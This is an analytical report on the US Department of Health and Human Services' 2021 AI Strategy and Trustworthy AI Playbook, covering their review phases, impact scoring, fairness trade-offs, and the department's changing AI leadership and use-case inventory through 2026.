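# The 2021 HHS Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Trustworthy AI Playbook

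## What the 2021 Strategy set out to do

The HHS Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the "2021 Strategy") is a seven-page document, dated January 2021, in which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained how it meant to use, fund and oversee artificial intelligence across the department. It was the department's first such strategy. In September 2021 HHS followed it with the Trustworthy AI Playbook, a longer, non-binding guide for managers who build or buy AI systems for the department. A Chief AI Officer, a post HHS had just created, led both efforts. HHS has since issued two more department-wide plans, in January 2025 and, under a new administration, in December 2025.

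### The department and its roles

HHS is a cabinet department with about 80,000 employees and a 2022 budget of $1.63 trillion. It began in 1953 as the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The Secretary heads it and a deputy secretary oversees operations, but operating divisions with their own missions run most of the programmes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and carry out biomedical research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) work on public health, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) run the large public health insurance programmes. Staff divisions support the Secretary with department-wide work.

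HHS therefore deals with AI as a regulator, payer, funder, and user. With software that reads chest scans, for example, FDA decides whether the maker may sell it, CMS may pay for the scan, NIH may have funded the laboratory that trained the model, and another division may run similar software on its own data. A rule that suits one of these roles can work badly for another, so it is hard to write a single AI strategy for the department in more than general terms.

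### What the White House had asked for

The 2021 Strategy followed from two executive orders and a memorandum. The earliest was Executive Order 13859, the Trump administration's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is mostly about research and industry. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority in their budget proposals, and all agencies had to review their data and models for material that outside researchers could use. The order also directed six officials, including the HHS Secretary, to favour AI work when allocating high-performance computing. It required the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to write guidance on regulating AI. Regulators then had 180 days to submit plans for following it.

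The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) finished that guidance, memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), in November 2020. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) puts the delay at about 16 months. The memorandum covers only AI that companies and others develop and deploy outside the federal government. It lists ten principles, starting with public trust, but generally favours restraint in regulation. Agencies were not to hold AI to "an impossibly high standard". They were to compare the risk of an AI system with the risk of going without it, and to match the strictness of any rule to the degree of risk. They could also choose not to regulate. Each regulator had to send OMB a plan by 17 May 2021, setting out which statutes let it regulate AI, what AI-related information it collected from companies, which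 barriers stakeholders had reported and what rules it was considering.

Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* objected that the ten principles amount to a checklist agencies must complete before regulating. It cited HHS as one department with more regulating to do, since HHS still had to learn how to enforce non-discrimination law when an algorithm allocates health services.

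HHS answered the memorandum, which most agencies did not. By November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from only five of the 41 agencies they examined, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. HHS had identified 11 statutes, more than 32 active collections of information, 12 priority uses of AI, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The researchers called this response exemplary and thought the department's earlier strategy work probably explained it, which is a reasonable inference from the public documents they used.

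Executive Order 13960, which the Federal Register (2020) printed on 8 December 2020, set nine principles for the AI that federal agencies design, buy or use. The Playbook later turned principles of this kind into reviews. The order also gave each agency 30 days to name a responsible official. Every year, the agency had to inventory its current and planned uses of AI and publish what it lawfully could. If a system fell short of the order, the agency had 120 days after completing the inventory to approve a plan to fix or retire it, and was to try to carry out the plan within another 180 days.

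The order does not apply to AI research and development, which presumably includes much of NIH's work, or to AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. It also gave OMB 180 days to publish a roadmap for more detailed policy. HHS released its strategy about seven weeks after the order, when it had the principles but no official guidance on how to apply them. Lawrence and colleagues found that OMB had still not published the roadmap in late 2022.

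### The text

Planning for the strategy started in 2019, well before the second order, according to the account Oki Mek, the first Chief AI Officer, gave in Nextgov's *HHS Makes Strategic Moves to Achieve Ultimate ‘Artificial Intelligence Ambition’* (2021). He said that through 2020 the department held workshops and leadership meetings and assessed its readiness for AI, and that a common request was for one document with goals everyone could work toward. The Secretary's immediate office and the Office of the Chief Information Officer then wrote it together. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Mek released the strategy on LinkedIn on 24 January 2021. President Trump had left office four days earlier, so the next administration would have to carry it out.

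HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021) opens with the ambition to use AI to "solve previously unsolvable problems". HHS did not list the problems it had in mind. Some of the later examples are ambitious, such as finding new approaches to behavioural conditions with many interacting causes, but others are routine office work, such as cutting repetitive tasks or picking out risky grants for closer review.

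The 2021 Strategy defines three aims. "Adoption" means that staff across the department become familiar and comfortable with AI and fluent in it. "Scaling" means applying lessons from a pilot in other domains. "Acceleration" means doing both faster. Defining adoption as a state of mind among employees is a little odd, because a department could achieve it without putting any useful system into service. HHS gave no starting level or target for any of the three aims.

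HHS then divided its work into areas where it leads, as a regulator and a funder, and areas where it responds to others. As a regulator, it promised further standards for "safe and transparent AI use", but it also presented AI as a way to reduce regulatory burdens, so AI was both something to regulate and a tool for regulators. Its plans as a funder were clearer. HHS, the largest grant-making agency in the federal government, would encourage grant recipients to consider AI, give priority to programmes that use it in trustworthy ways, and use AI in its own grant-making to catch waste and fraud.

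The responding half of the Strategy covers HHS's work with universities, companies, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments. HHS would work with these partners to find useful applications and gaps that call for government involvement. It expected to set up public-private partnerships with expertise from both sides, shared data and models, oversight in proportion to risk, and use cases with clear criteria for success.

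Both halves of the strategy contain very little about HHS's role as a payer. HHS called itself a "purchaser of healthcare" in the introduction and mentioned payments once among its regulatory responsibilities. The summary figure, as Nextgov described it, shows HHS as a regulator, investor, convener and catalyst, but not as a purchaser. Yet HHS spends most of its money through Medicare and Medicaid, and what those programmes agree to pay for probably affects hospitals' use of AI at least as much as any grant. The strategy doesn't explain how CMS should decide what to pay for.

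The practical commitments come under four focus areas:

1. **Workforce and culture.** HHS would train staff, tell them regularly how the department was using AI, and invite every employee to suggest uses.
2. **Innovation and research.** It would form new partnerships, pass shared priorities to the divisions to guide their research grants, and keep track of AI projects inside the department.
3. **Shared tools.** It would open up access to tools, data and good practice so that divisions stopped duplicating each other's work.
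4. **Ethical and trustworthy use.** It would translate Executive Order 13960 for the divisions, write principles specific to HHS, apply existing cybersecurity frameworks to AI, and promote the evaluation of AI for accuracy, effectiveness and health equity.

This is close to the standard form of a federal AI strategy at the time. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Synergy in the Federal Space*, a comparison by Ciesielski and Alterovitz for the Department of Veterans Affairs, found four pillars common to the existing departmental strategies: workforce, research and innovation, infrastructure, and governance. The HHS areas match these almost one for one, partly because only five of the 15 executive departments had a strategy and the HHS strategy was one of the five used to identify the pillars.

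### The machinery

HHS planned an AI Council to carry out the strategy. The council would turn the strategy into priorities, oversee the work using performance plans, timelines and key performance indicators, and report on progress annually to the Secretary and the HHS Management Council. It would also build partnerships and keep the department's approach in line with White House guidance.

The strategy does not say who would sit on the council. Mek told Nextgov that the chair would be a senior official who reports directly to the Secretary, Mek would be co-chair, and the other members would be leaders from the operating and staff divisions. Mek wanted members, including non-technical people, who knew their division's mission well and had some experience with AI or interest in it. A chair who reported directly to the Secretary would have given the council some influence, but the strategy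 does not require this, so a later Secretary could drop the arrangement without departing from the strategy.

HHS planned a Community of Practice under the council to connect the people who build AI with the programme leaders and health scientists who use it. Members would share lessons and tools and advise one another on which pilots deserved wider use. They could also volunteer for the council's work groups. The council was responsible for finding resources for the community. HHS still runs the community, which is now open to all its employees, and uses it to bring issues to the department's AI Governance Board.

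The divisions kept most of the control. They would continue to run pilots, write policies and regulations for their own fields, evaluate AI uses and mitigate risk. HHS promised to "enable" this work and provide a shared framework of guidance. The arrangement made sense in that FDA knows far more about the safety of device software than a central committee could. But the council would have to rely on persuasion. It could set indicators and report when a division missed one, but the strategy gave it no power to halt a system and attached no consequences to poor results.

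### Commitments and omissions

HHS did commit to some things that an outsider could later check: the council and its annual reports, the Community of Practice, the inventory and the department's own principles for AI. GovernmentCIO Media's *HHS Establishes ‘AI Ambition’ in New Strategy* quotes Perryn Ashmore, then the department's Chief Information Officer, assigning the inventory and the review of existing systems to Mek.

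The strategy leaves out a good deal, though. It gives no budget, and although the council is to "invest in" the focus areas, no amount or source of money is specified. It sets no deadlines apart from the yearly report. Executive Order 13960 had set a timetable for the inventory and for fixing or retiring systems that fell short, but the strategy repeats the inventory without the dates and omits retirement. It also doesn't sort AI systems by risk, although Office of Management and Budget guidance had recommended a tiered approach to private AI two months earlier. It mentions "risk-based oversight" only once, in the passage on partnerships, and defines no risk levels or method. It provides no enforcement, either against a division that ignores the strategy or on behalf of a person whom an AI system has treated wrongly.

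The most telling feature of the strategy may be that it treats trust mainly as a means to adoption. HHS called trust and confidence "of paramount importance to successful AI adoption". Both M-21-06 and Executive Order 13960 make nearly the same argument, that AI adoption will depend on public trust. On this reasoning, people will not use systems they distrust, so a department that wants more AI has to earn their confidence.

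But people can trust a system that performs badly. If a model that ranks patients for extra care systematically misjudges one group and nobody notices, confidence stays high and use keeps growing, so measuring adoption would not reveal the problem. HHS also asked for "non-biased" systems and for compliance with federal civil rights laws, which apply whether or not anyone has lost confidence. HHS has hosted another version of the strategy, with the same title and month, that lacks this wording and the reference to health equity. Reporters in January 2021 quoted phrases that occur only in the fuller version, so Mek very likely released that one.

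There is a fair case for starting a first strategy with adoption. HHS had no inventory of its AI systems yet, which made it hard to assign them risk levels. The council could not command the divisions, so it needed an argument that programme managers would accept out of self-interest, such as "people will not use what they do not trust". Ciesielski and Alterovitz add that when programmes inside one department approach AI separately, they end up with conflicting standards and pay for the same work twice, so even a broad common document has some value. Their reasoning is sensible, though they were writing for a department that had just produced its own strategy, and they did not measure whether strategies bring these benefits.

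This defence is more convincing for the missing risk tiers than for the missing dates. HHS did not yet know enough to set tiers, but the executive order already included a timetable for the inventory. HHS could have copied it into the strategy and named an official for each step.

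## How the Playbook turns principles into reviews and risk scores

In the 2021 Strategy, HHS promised to write its own AI principles and to translate Executive Order 13960 for the divisions. HHS's *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (2021) does both, in 109 slides. HHS wrote it for senior leaders in the divisions, who set policy and decide on AI investments, and for the programme and project managers who oversee individual systems. Eleven representatives contributed, from seven divisions that included FDA, CDC and CMS but not NIH.

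HHS said the Playbook is not "a formal policy or standard" and only "encouraged" divisions to check existing systems against it and read it before introducing new ones. GovCIO Media's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website* quotes a social media post in which Mek cited unnamed studies showing that about 85% of AI projects fail and said the Playbook would help more of them succeed.

### Six principles from nine

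HHS reduced the order's nine principles to six, and matched them as follows:

| Playbook principle | Meaning | Principles in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Fair / impartial | People inside and outside the agency check that the system treats everyone equitably | 1. Lawful and respectful of our nation's values |
| Transparent / explainable | People can understand how the system uses their data and makes decisions | 5. Understandable; 8. Transparent |
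| Responsible / accountable | Policies name who answers for each aspect of the system, from initiation to decommissioning | 6. Responsible and traceable; 7. Regularly monitored; 9. Accountable |
| Safe / secure | The agency protects the system from risks that could cause physical or digital harm | 4. Safe, secure, and resilient |
| Privacy | The agency uses data only for its stated purpose, with the approval of the data's owner or steward | 4. Safe, secure, and resilient |
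| Robust / reliable | The system can learn from humans and other systems, and its outputs are accurate and consistent with its design | 2. Purposeful and performance-driven; 3. Accurate, reliable, and effective |

Some of these matches are loose. HHS matched privacy to the order's fourth principle, which is about vulnerabilities and attacks and doesn't mention privacy. The first principle does mention privacy, but HHS matched it only to fairness. This matters because security keeps outsiders away from data, while privacy also limits what the agency itself may do with it.

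HHS kept less of the order's second principle, which directs agencies to look for uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". HHS placed it under reliability, but its definition of reliability doesn't include weighing benefits against risks. The first of the Playbook's reviews does include that comparison, but omits the word "significantly".

The six principles probably fit the order's nine poorly because they are older than the order. The consulting firm Deloitte (2020) announced a framework with the same six dimensions in August 2020, more than three months before the order, and HHS cited that framework as the source for its overview. In both versions, algorithms, attributes and correlations should be "open to inspection". HHS seems to have taken a general business framework and sorted the government's principles into it. Six principles are easier to remember than nine,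 but the order is binding and the Playbook is not, so a manager who relied on the six definitions alone could miss something the order requires.

### Four phases and four reviews

HHS divided the life of an AI system into four phases, matched them to its existing framework for IT projects, and attached a review to each. Every review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal ("declined").

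In the first phase, initiation and concept, a team defines the problem and decides whether AI is a sensible way to solve it. The team estimates costs and benefits in dollars, starts a privacy assessment and considers what the model should predict. A model that accurately predicts the wrong thing can still do harm. For example, a model that uses past health spending to measure medical need will underestimate the needs of Black patients, because they tend to spend less than White patients with the same needs.

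Leaders then hold a Business Case Review, where they ask whether the team has considered approaches without AI, whether the division already has a suitable system, and whether the benefits justify the cost and the risks. An approved project gets funding and moves to design. A conditionally approved project also gets funding, but the team has to change the concept first. If leaders decline the project, the team puts it on hold or abandons it.

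The team also decides at this stage whether to build the system, buy it, or do some of both. Building it gives the agency the most control over training and testing, but requires experienced data scientists. An agency that buys a finished product knows less about how the vendor trained it and can change less after deployment. HHS therefore advised agencies to use the contract to secure access to data, design documents and test results. This is good advice, since an agency probably has much less leverage after it signs. In the hybrid approach, the agency customises a vendor's pre-trained model and develops some algorithms itself, so it has to check both the vendor's documents and its own work.

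The second phase, research and design, ends with an Initial Risk Review covering all six principles. Reviewers assess whether the team has checked the data for errors and bias, whether users can understand the documentation, and whether the team has identified weaknesses an attacker could exploit. They also set the requirements for testing. An approved model goes into development, but if the approval is conditional, the team must first change its documents, risk controls or test requirements. If the model is declined, the team redesigns, shelves or discards it.

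The Risk Validation Review takes place near the end of the third phase (develop, train and deploy) and is the last check before the system goes live. Reviewers compare the test results with the earlier requirements and look at the results of simulated attacks. They can approve the model for deployment, approve it on the condition that the team first deals with the remaining risks, or decline it, in which case it is put on hold or retired. A model with known bias can still launch if the team has documented and justified its decision to accept the bias. That is realistic, but HHS set no limit on how much bias a team could justify.

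In the final phase, operate and maintain, leaders hold a Routine Review at least once a year. They check for security problems, unresolved incidents and data drift, meaning changes in the data that make the model less accurate over time. If they reject the system, the agency pauses or retires it. Conditional approval is weaker here than in the earlier phases because the system is already running. HHS called for further steps to reduce the risks, but it set no deadline for them and did not tell agencies to switch the system off in the meantime.

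HHS addressed the checklists to "leaders" and did not require the decision-maker to be independent of the project. The existing IT framework may provide someone who is, but if it doesn't, a manager under pressure to deliver could approve their own system.

### The impact score

The reviews rely mostly on judgement, but HHS also included a scoring system for how much damage an AI system could do. The team scores the system on six factors and adds up the points:

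| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Human attendance | Attended 0; unattended 10 |
| Most sensitive data it can access | Public 0; ordinary operational data 5; personal or health data 55; critical data, data that could affect life or safety, or very large volumes of operational data 90 |
| Network access | None 0; internal or external 5; both 10 |
| Impact of its output | Routine internal work 5; routine work affecting outside organisations or the public 25; critical operations, health or safety 90 |
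| Account privileges | No account 0; standard 10; one administrator account 35; several 40 |
| Acting on its own insights | Takes no action 0; acts after human review 5; acts without review 10 |

The total gives the potential adverse impact level, which determines some of the safeguards:

| Total | Level | Effects of an error | Safeguards HHS recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35 | Low | Minimal | May not need a digital identity |
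| 36–55 | Moderate | Limited, minor or temporary | Digital identity, with a sponsor and a custodian who recertify every year |
| 56–90 | High | Serious or long-term | As for moderate, with independent testing "strongly recommended" |
| 91 and over | Critical | Severe or catastrophic | As for high, with recertification every six months |

A digital identity is a record that distinguishes the software from other users of an agency's systems, so that the agency can control and trace what the software does. The sponsor is a federal employee responsible for compliance, and the custodian, who may be a contractor, manages the system day to day. To recertify, they confirm that they are still responsible for it. HHS included digital identities partly for practical reasons. In one of its examples, software starts emailing out confidential data, and officials are slow to take it offline because it has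 no proper identity.

HHS illustrated the rating with a tool that reads handwritten medical documents and flags anomalies for a person to check. It rated the tool "high" but did not publish the scores. One plausible set of scores totals 85, which is high: the tool is attended (0), uses health data (55), connects to both networks (10), affects routine internal work (5), has a standard account (10) and acts after human review (5). But a tool that processes thousands of documents might well run unattended, which would raise the total to 95, or critical.

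Any system with access to personal or health data will rate at least high risk. The data alone scores 55 points, the top of the moderate band, and every system gets at least 5 more for its output, so the minimum is 60. This is a sensible precaution, but in a department that handles so much health data, the score does little to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. A simple tool for sorting patients' letters could get the same rating as a much more consequential system.

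The scores come from the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), which HHS cites in note 20. The Federal CISO Council, a committee of the government's information security chiefs, wrote it with the General Services Administration, which supports other agencies. They designed the matrix for the narrower purpose of helping agencies decide when automated software needs its own identity, and considered ethics only where it affected that decision. This is why data access and account privileges count for so much. A system that works unattended and acts without human review gets only 20 points for its independence, out of a possible 250. The matrix has no factor for accuracy, bias or the number of people affected.

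HHS also left out the original's "triggers", which are answers that set a minimum level whatever the total. In the original, software whose output affects health or safety is automatically rated critical. In HHS's version, such a system could score 90 for its output and nothing for the other five factors, and so be rated only high. Few real systems would score exactly that, but an attended, offline tool that gives medical advice from public data could.

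The guidance on choosing scores differs in a similar way. HHS told teams to use the "most likely scenario", whereas the Federal CISO Council and GSA describe the output factor as a worst case. The worst case seems the better guide for a medical system that usually works well but occasionally makes a dangerous mistake.

HHS adopted the Federal CISO Council and GSA's schedule for recertification, but not their schedule for bias reviews. They recommend a bias review every six months for critical systems, while HHS's Routine Review, which includes bias, need only happen once a year.

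### A fraud detector that passes its test

In another of HHS's examples, an agency that pays for health services builds a model to flag possible fraud in medical bills, and a staff member investigates each flag. Under the sample test plan, the model must catch more than 90% of frauds and wrongly flag less than 10% of honest claims. If fraud is rare, a model can meet both of these reasonable-sounding targets even though most of its flags are wrong.

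Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. A model exactly at the two limits would catch 900 of them. It would also flag 10% of the 99,000 honest claims, or 9,900, so only about one in 12 flagged claims would be fraudulent.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10,000 of the claims were fraudulent, half of the same model's flags would be correct. With 1,000 fraudulent claims, it could match that only by wrongly flagging no more than about 0.9% of honest claims. An agency therefore needs a target for precision. HHS defined the term in an appendix but left it out of the sample plan. The plan's targets were only examples, and HHS told teams to consider the consequences of errors when setting their own. But a manager who copied the sample targets could approve a system that sends investigators after thousands of honest providers.

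### Trade-offs

HHS acknowledged that its principles can conflict. Making a model fairer may make it less accurate, and the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain. Explanations can also help attackers, and sharing data for research can weaken privacy. HHS asked teams to document and justify their choices but did not rank the principles.

The Playbook suggested that an agency might put accuracy ahead of explainability when a system directly affects someone's health, for example by making a diagnosis. The argument is that a wrong diagnosis does more harm than an unexplained one. But a doctor who can see why a model reached its conclusion has a better chance of noticing when it is wrong, so explanations may matter most in these cases. Whether accuracy should come first probably depends on how much more accurate the unexplained model is and whether a doctor checks its results.

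Measures of fairness can also conflict, which HHS did not discuss. The Playbook's appendix lists more than a dozen metrics and leaves teams to choose. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another need extra care, and a perfect model offers care to exactly those people. The model has no "equal opportunity difference", because everyone who needs care gets it. But it fails "statistical parity", which compares how often each group receives the favourable outcome. It also fails the four-fifths rule, a rough test for discrimination, because one group receives care only half as often as the other. A team could make this model look fair or unfair by its choice of metric, so it should have to explain that choice before it sees the results. HHS did at least place the choice in the design phase, before testing.

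### AI outside the department

The final chapter is about AI that companies and others develop. It is much shorter than the guidance on HHS's own systems and follows the restrained approach of M-21-06. For divisions that regulate, HHS suggested rules under each principle, including bias reviews, disclosure requirements, minimum security controls and performance thresholds. It also summarised four alternatives to regulation from the memorandum: pilot programmes, voluntary standards, better access to federal data and models, and public communication.

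An appendix lists 11 statutes that may give HHS authority over AI, the same number HHS reported to the Office of Management and Budget. Five are anti-discrimination laws, which the department can enforce when an AI system discriminates unlawfully in a programme that HHS funds. Others cover medical devices, mammography and health information technology. Two give HHS only indirect authority, through rules on statistical confidentiality and breaches of health data. The list omits the Social Security Act, the basis of Medicare and Medicaid, so HHS again said little about its role as a payer.

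The list also contains a serious editing mistake. The entry describing the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which FDA regulates medical devices, has the title and citation of the Education Amendments of 1972, a law against sex discrimination in education.

### Voluntary wording and older technology

Much of the Playbook lists things that teams "should" do or "consider". Other policies required some of these steps, such as privacy assessments and the security authorisation a system needs before it can operate. Teams could more easily skip the parts specific to AI, such as fairness metrics, explainability requirements and independent testing. By contrast, HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB M-25-21* (2025) has a section on terminating AI that does not comply.

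Some evidence suggests that voluntary guidance has little effect on federal departments. In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) studied the response to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from October 2022. Only five of 15 departments mentioned it by name in public records, and the researchers thought that executive orders and public concern about AI had probably mattered more. Because the study relied on public records, it would have missed any influence that those records didn't show. The Playbook was more likely to have an effect than the Blueprint, because it came from within HHS and explained an order that the department's divisions had to follow.

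The Playbook's age is a bigger problem now. HHS published it 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the advice assumes a model that predicts one thing, such as fraud or disease. A team can measure how often such a model is right, but a large language model is much harder to test because it can write about almost anything and may be used for many tasks. HHS covered chatbots, but mainly as systems with trained responses that staff update when a policy changes. It gave no specific advice on invented answers or on attackers who hide instructions in the text a model reads.

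Much of the general advice still applies, including the questions about purpose, responsibility and vendors' documents, but the testing guidance needed substantial changes. CMS published the first version of its own AI playbook in the same month as the department's, and CMS (2024) lists a "complete rewrite" of it in May 2024.

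## The Chief AI Officer, the AI Council and the inventory in practice

HHS could not make its divisions use the Playbook, so adoption depended heavily on the Chief AI Officer (CAIO) and the AI Council, which were mainly responsible for promoting it. At least five people have held the CAIO post since December 2020, three of them only as acting officials, and HHS has moved the post out of the Chief Information Officer's office and back again.

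### Mek's fourteen months

According to the official biography in GovExec's *Oki Mek*, Mek became CAIO on 14 December 2020, six days after the Federal Register printed Executive Order 13960. He was the first CAIO in the federal government. He had been a senior adviser to the department's Chief Information Officer (CIO), and before that worked on a blockchain project that analysed HHS's purchasing data.

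The chief AI officer's job was narrower than the title suggests. In Nextgov's *HHS Names First Ever Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021), Perryn Ashmore, then the CIO, said he had named Mek CAIO "for the Office of the Chief Information Officer". Mek was to coordinate that office's work on the executive order, take part in interagency bodies and follow a roadmap that Associate Deputy Secretary Charles Keckler had developed. That made Mek a member of the CIO's staff with some department-wide assignments, and nothing in Ashmore's description gave him power over the divisions.

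The CIO had little of that power to delegate to him. The Federal IT Acquisition Reform Act was meant to strengthen CIOs, but HHS leaders never fully supported that part of the law, according to Federal News Network's *HHS CIO regains authority in latest reorganization* (2026). In 2014 they told the Office of Management and Budget and members of Congress that putting the CIO in charge of every IT project in the department would not work. If the CIO could not direct an IT project at NIH, someone on the CIO's staff was unlikely to have much say over an AI project there.

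Mek seems to have run into this problem. He wanted a virtual sandbox where staff could try out AI on a small scale, like one the Defense Department had. FedScoop's *HHS’s first chief AI officer departs after 1 year* reports that the sandbox would have required more money, a larger team and "convening authority", presumably the power to call the divisions together. Mek had asked for all three before he left, a year into the job, but FedScoop did not link the requests to his departure.

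Mek left on 26 February 2022, according to *HHS taps new CIO as AI chief departs* in Becker's Hospital Review, about two weeks before Karl Mathias took over as CIO. Ashmore had made the AI use case inventory one of Mek's first duties, but Mek left it for his successor to develop.

### Out of the CIO's office and back

By 2024 HHS was again looking for a permanent CAIO. Micky Tripathi was filling in while also running the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which works mainly on standards for the software that hospitals and doctors use. That year HHS also made Tripathi Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy and moved the CAIO, chief technology officer and chief data officer posts into his office. GovCIO Media's *Micky Tripathi* describes a new structure in which the CAIO reported to the chief technology officer, who reported to Tripathi.

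The move had some advantages. It brought the CAIO closer to the top of the department, since the national coordinator reports directly to the Secretary, although the CAIO was still two steps below Tripathi. Tripathi still relied on persuasion, but he planned to offer the divisions something more persuasive than a strategy document: free help from teams of technical experts when needed, so that they would not have to hire their own. In FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*, he added that he wanted clear AI policies so that employees would not "shy away" from the tools for fear of breaking a rule.

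The drawback was that ONC deals mostly with organizations outside HHS. One HHS source told Federal News Network that mixing it with internal operations "was dumb". The source was anonymous and spoke when HHS was already undoing the arrangement, so the remark is weak evidence, but the objection is reasonable because the person writing AI policy for HHS's own staff no longer worked in the office responsible for much of their technology. But HHS influences far more AI through hospitals and software companies than it runs itself, which is a reason to keep the CAIO close to the people who deal with them. Federal News Network found that former officials were divided at the time.

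There was little time to test the structure. Meghan Dierks started as the permanent CAIO on 30 December 2024, according to FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios*, three weeks before the administration changed. At the end of April 2025, Politico reported that Peter Bowman-Davis, a senior adviser in the Secretary's office who was on leave from Yale, had become CAIO. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps AI chief* notes that Politico relied on internal documents and an unnamed official, and that HHS would not comment. If the report was right, Bowman-Davis briefly worked closer to the Secretary than any other CAIO.

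Clark Minor, who had spent much of his career at the software company Palantir, became CIO in May 2025. By December he was also acting CAIO, and he signed the December 2025 Strategy in both roles. Combining the jobs gave the person in charge of AI direct control of the CIO's staff and systems, but he also had to divide his attention between AI, cybersecurity and a CIO's other duties.

It also returned the post to the CIO in practice before HHS did so formally. On 31 March 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was reversing the 2024 reorganisation and putting all three technology posts back under the CIO, and that ONC would lead coordination on AI use in clinical care. This division of labour doesn't seem strict. A few months later, according to GovCIO Media's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption*, the deputy CAIO, Arman Sharma, presented the department's plans for clinical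 AI alongside the national coordinator.

Minor stepped down as CIO in July 2026. *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit* (Jamison, 2026) reported that Minor would stay on as an adviser and that his principal deputy, David Hong, would become acting CIO. The department's leadership page that month listed Sharma as deputy CAIO but nobody as CAIO. By 12 November 2026, Hong was both acting CIO and the department's acting top AI official, according to FedScoop's *Patrick Newbold to depart as top CMS tech official* (2026), published that day.

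Vacancies and acting appointments were common elsewhere too. In February 2026, Alder counted acting officials in seven of the ten roles listed for the CIO's office (*HHS reports changes in deputy IT, artificial intelligence leadership*). The following month, FDA, NIH and CDC all had acting CIOs. An AI chief who cannot give orders has to rely on working relationships with people in the divisions, which are hard to build when people on both sides keep changing.

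Some research supports this concern. Lawrence and colleagues cite a study of 22,000 federal regulations in which Bolton, Potter and Thrower found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads made it harder for presidents to advance their priority rules. Writing regulations differs from coordinating AI projects, but both need a senior official who keeps pressing for progress.

### The AI Council and the Community of Practice

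A year after HHS published the 2021 Strategy, the AI Council's governance model was still a draft. Mek showed it at a public event on AI in health IT on 14 January 2022, and ONC (2022) published the slides. The draft largely kept the structure Mek had outlined in 2021, in which division representatives provided "oversight and guidance".

The slides list four general topics on which the council could vote:

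- issuing formal recommendations
- setting AI priorities for the whole department
- approving work products that cover more than one part of HHS
- improving how the council itself operates

The list does not include a vote to approve or stop a particular AI system, which is consistent with the 2021 Strategy, since it left such decisions to the divisions. But the draft looks less strict than the Strategy in places. The Strategy called for performance measures and yearly reports, while the slides have the council "share AI progress with HHS leadership", with no timetable, and "maintain awareness" of the inventory. Slides omit detail, so a full charter could have kept the stricter terms. Even so, someone from a division who saw only this version would have expected an advisory forum that did little checking of results.

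There is little evidence of what the council went on to do. FedScoop's report on Mek's departure mentions a plan for the council to issue guidance on ethical algorithms in 2022, but that doesn't show that the council ever started work on it. The Community of Practice was further along. Mek's slides on the council have the heading "HHS AI Community of Practice" and the words "AI Office Updates", which suggests that he had already used them to brief its members. HHS also planned to use the community to improve employees' AI skills in 2022, and to hold lunchtime sessions with outside innovators.

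The council's yearly reports are harder to judge because the 2021 Strategy did not include a promise to publish them. The council may have delivered a report even if it is missing from the department's website.

The evidence is better on whether the arrangement stopped the divisions duplicating each other's work, which was one of its main purposes. In the December 2025 Strategy, HHS wrote that the divisions had "operated through federated governance" and that this had led to redundant use of resources and less sharing. A new administration has a reason to criticise what it inherited, especially in a document that argues for more central control. But the criticism is what one would expect of a council that could only make recommendations, and Minor's office was well placed to know how much the divisions were sharing.

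### Counting AI

The AI use case inventory is the part of HHS's AI governance that outsiders can examine most easily, because HHS has to publish it. Executive Order 13960 introduced the requirement, and Congress later wrote it into the defence authorisation act for 2023, so a president can no longer abolish it by revoking the order alone. Each entry is a "use case", a specific application of AI to a specific task. The Office of Management and Budget has agencies sort the entries by stage of development.

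HHS had 271 active or planned AI uses in fiscal year 2024, according to the December 2025 Strategy. The department did not yet have a count for fiscal 2025, but it projected that "new use cases" would increase by about 70%. If HHS meant the total, the inventory would grow to about 460 entries. If it meant only the number of new entries each year, the total could be quite different, and the Strategy doesn't give the number of new entries among the 271.

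The number of inventory entries is a poor measure of how much AI the department uses. A small pilot and a system that screens millions of insurance claims can each be one entry. A general-purpose chatbot may affect more people's daily work than a hundred specialised models, but it would add very little to the total. HHS has made ChatGPT available to all its employees, and FedScoop reported in November 2026 that CMS often put the share of its workforce using AI tools, including its own "CMS Chat", at roughly 80%.

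Usage figures have limits too. Patrick Newbold, then the CIO of CMS, said in September 2026 that his agency was moving away from "leading with AI" and would start from the outcomes it wanted. If AI helped achieve them, he said, "that's a good thing". Achieving outcomes is a more useful aim than adoption as the 2021 Strategy defined it, but it is harder to measure, since CMS would have to show that a service had improved and that AI was part of the reason.

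Counts are also difficult to compare over time because people disagree about what qualifies as AI. Before the inventories existed, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned a survey of AI across federal agencies. Lawrence and colleagues note that the survey required a large team, partly to decide whether each system met a definition of machine learning. HHS's many divisions report their own systems, so if one starts to include simple statistical tools, the inventory grows even though nobody has built anything. The executive order excludes research and development, which lowers the count.

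### The Stanford audit

Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, whose findings on the department's regulatory plan appear above, conducted the most systematic outside check on this period. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they divided the two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements.

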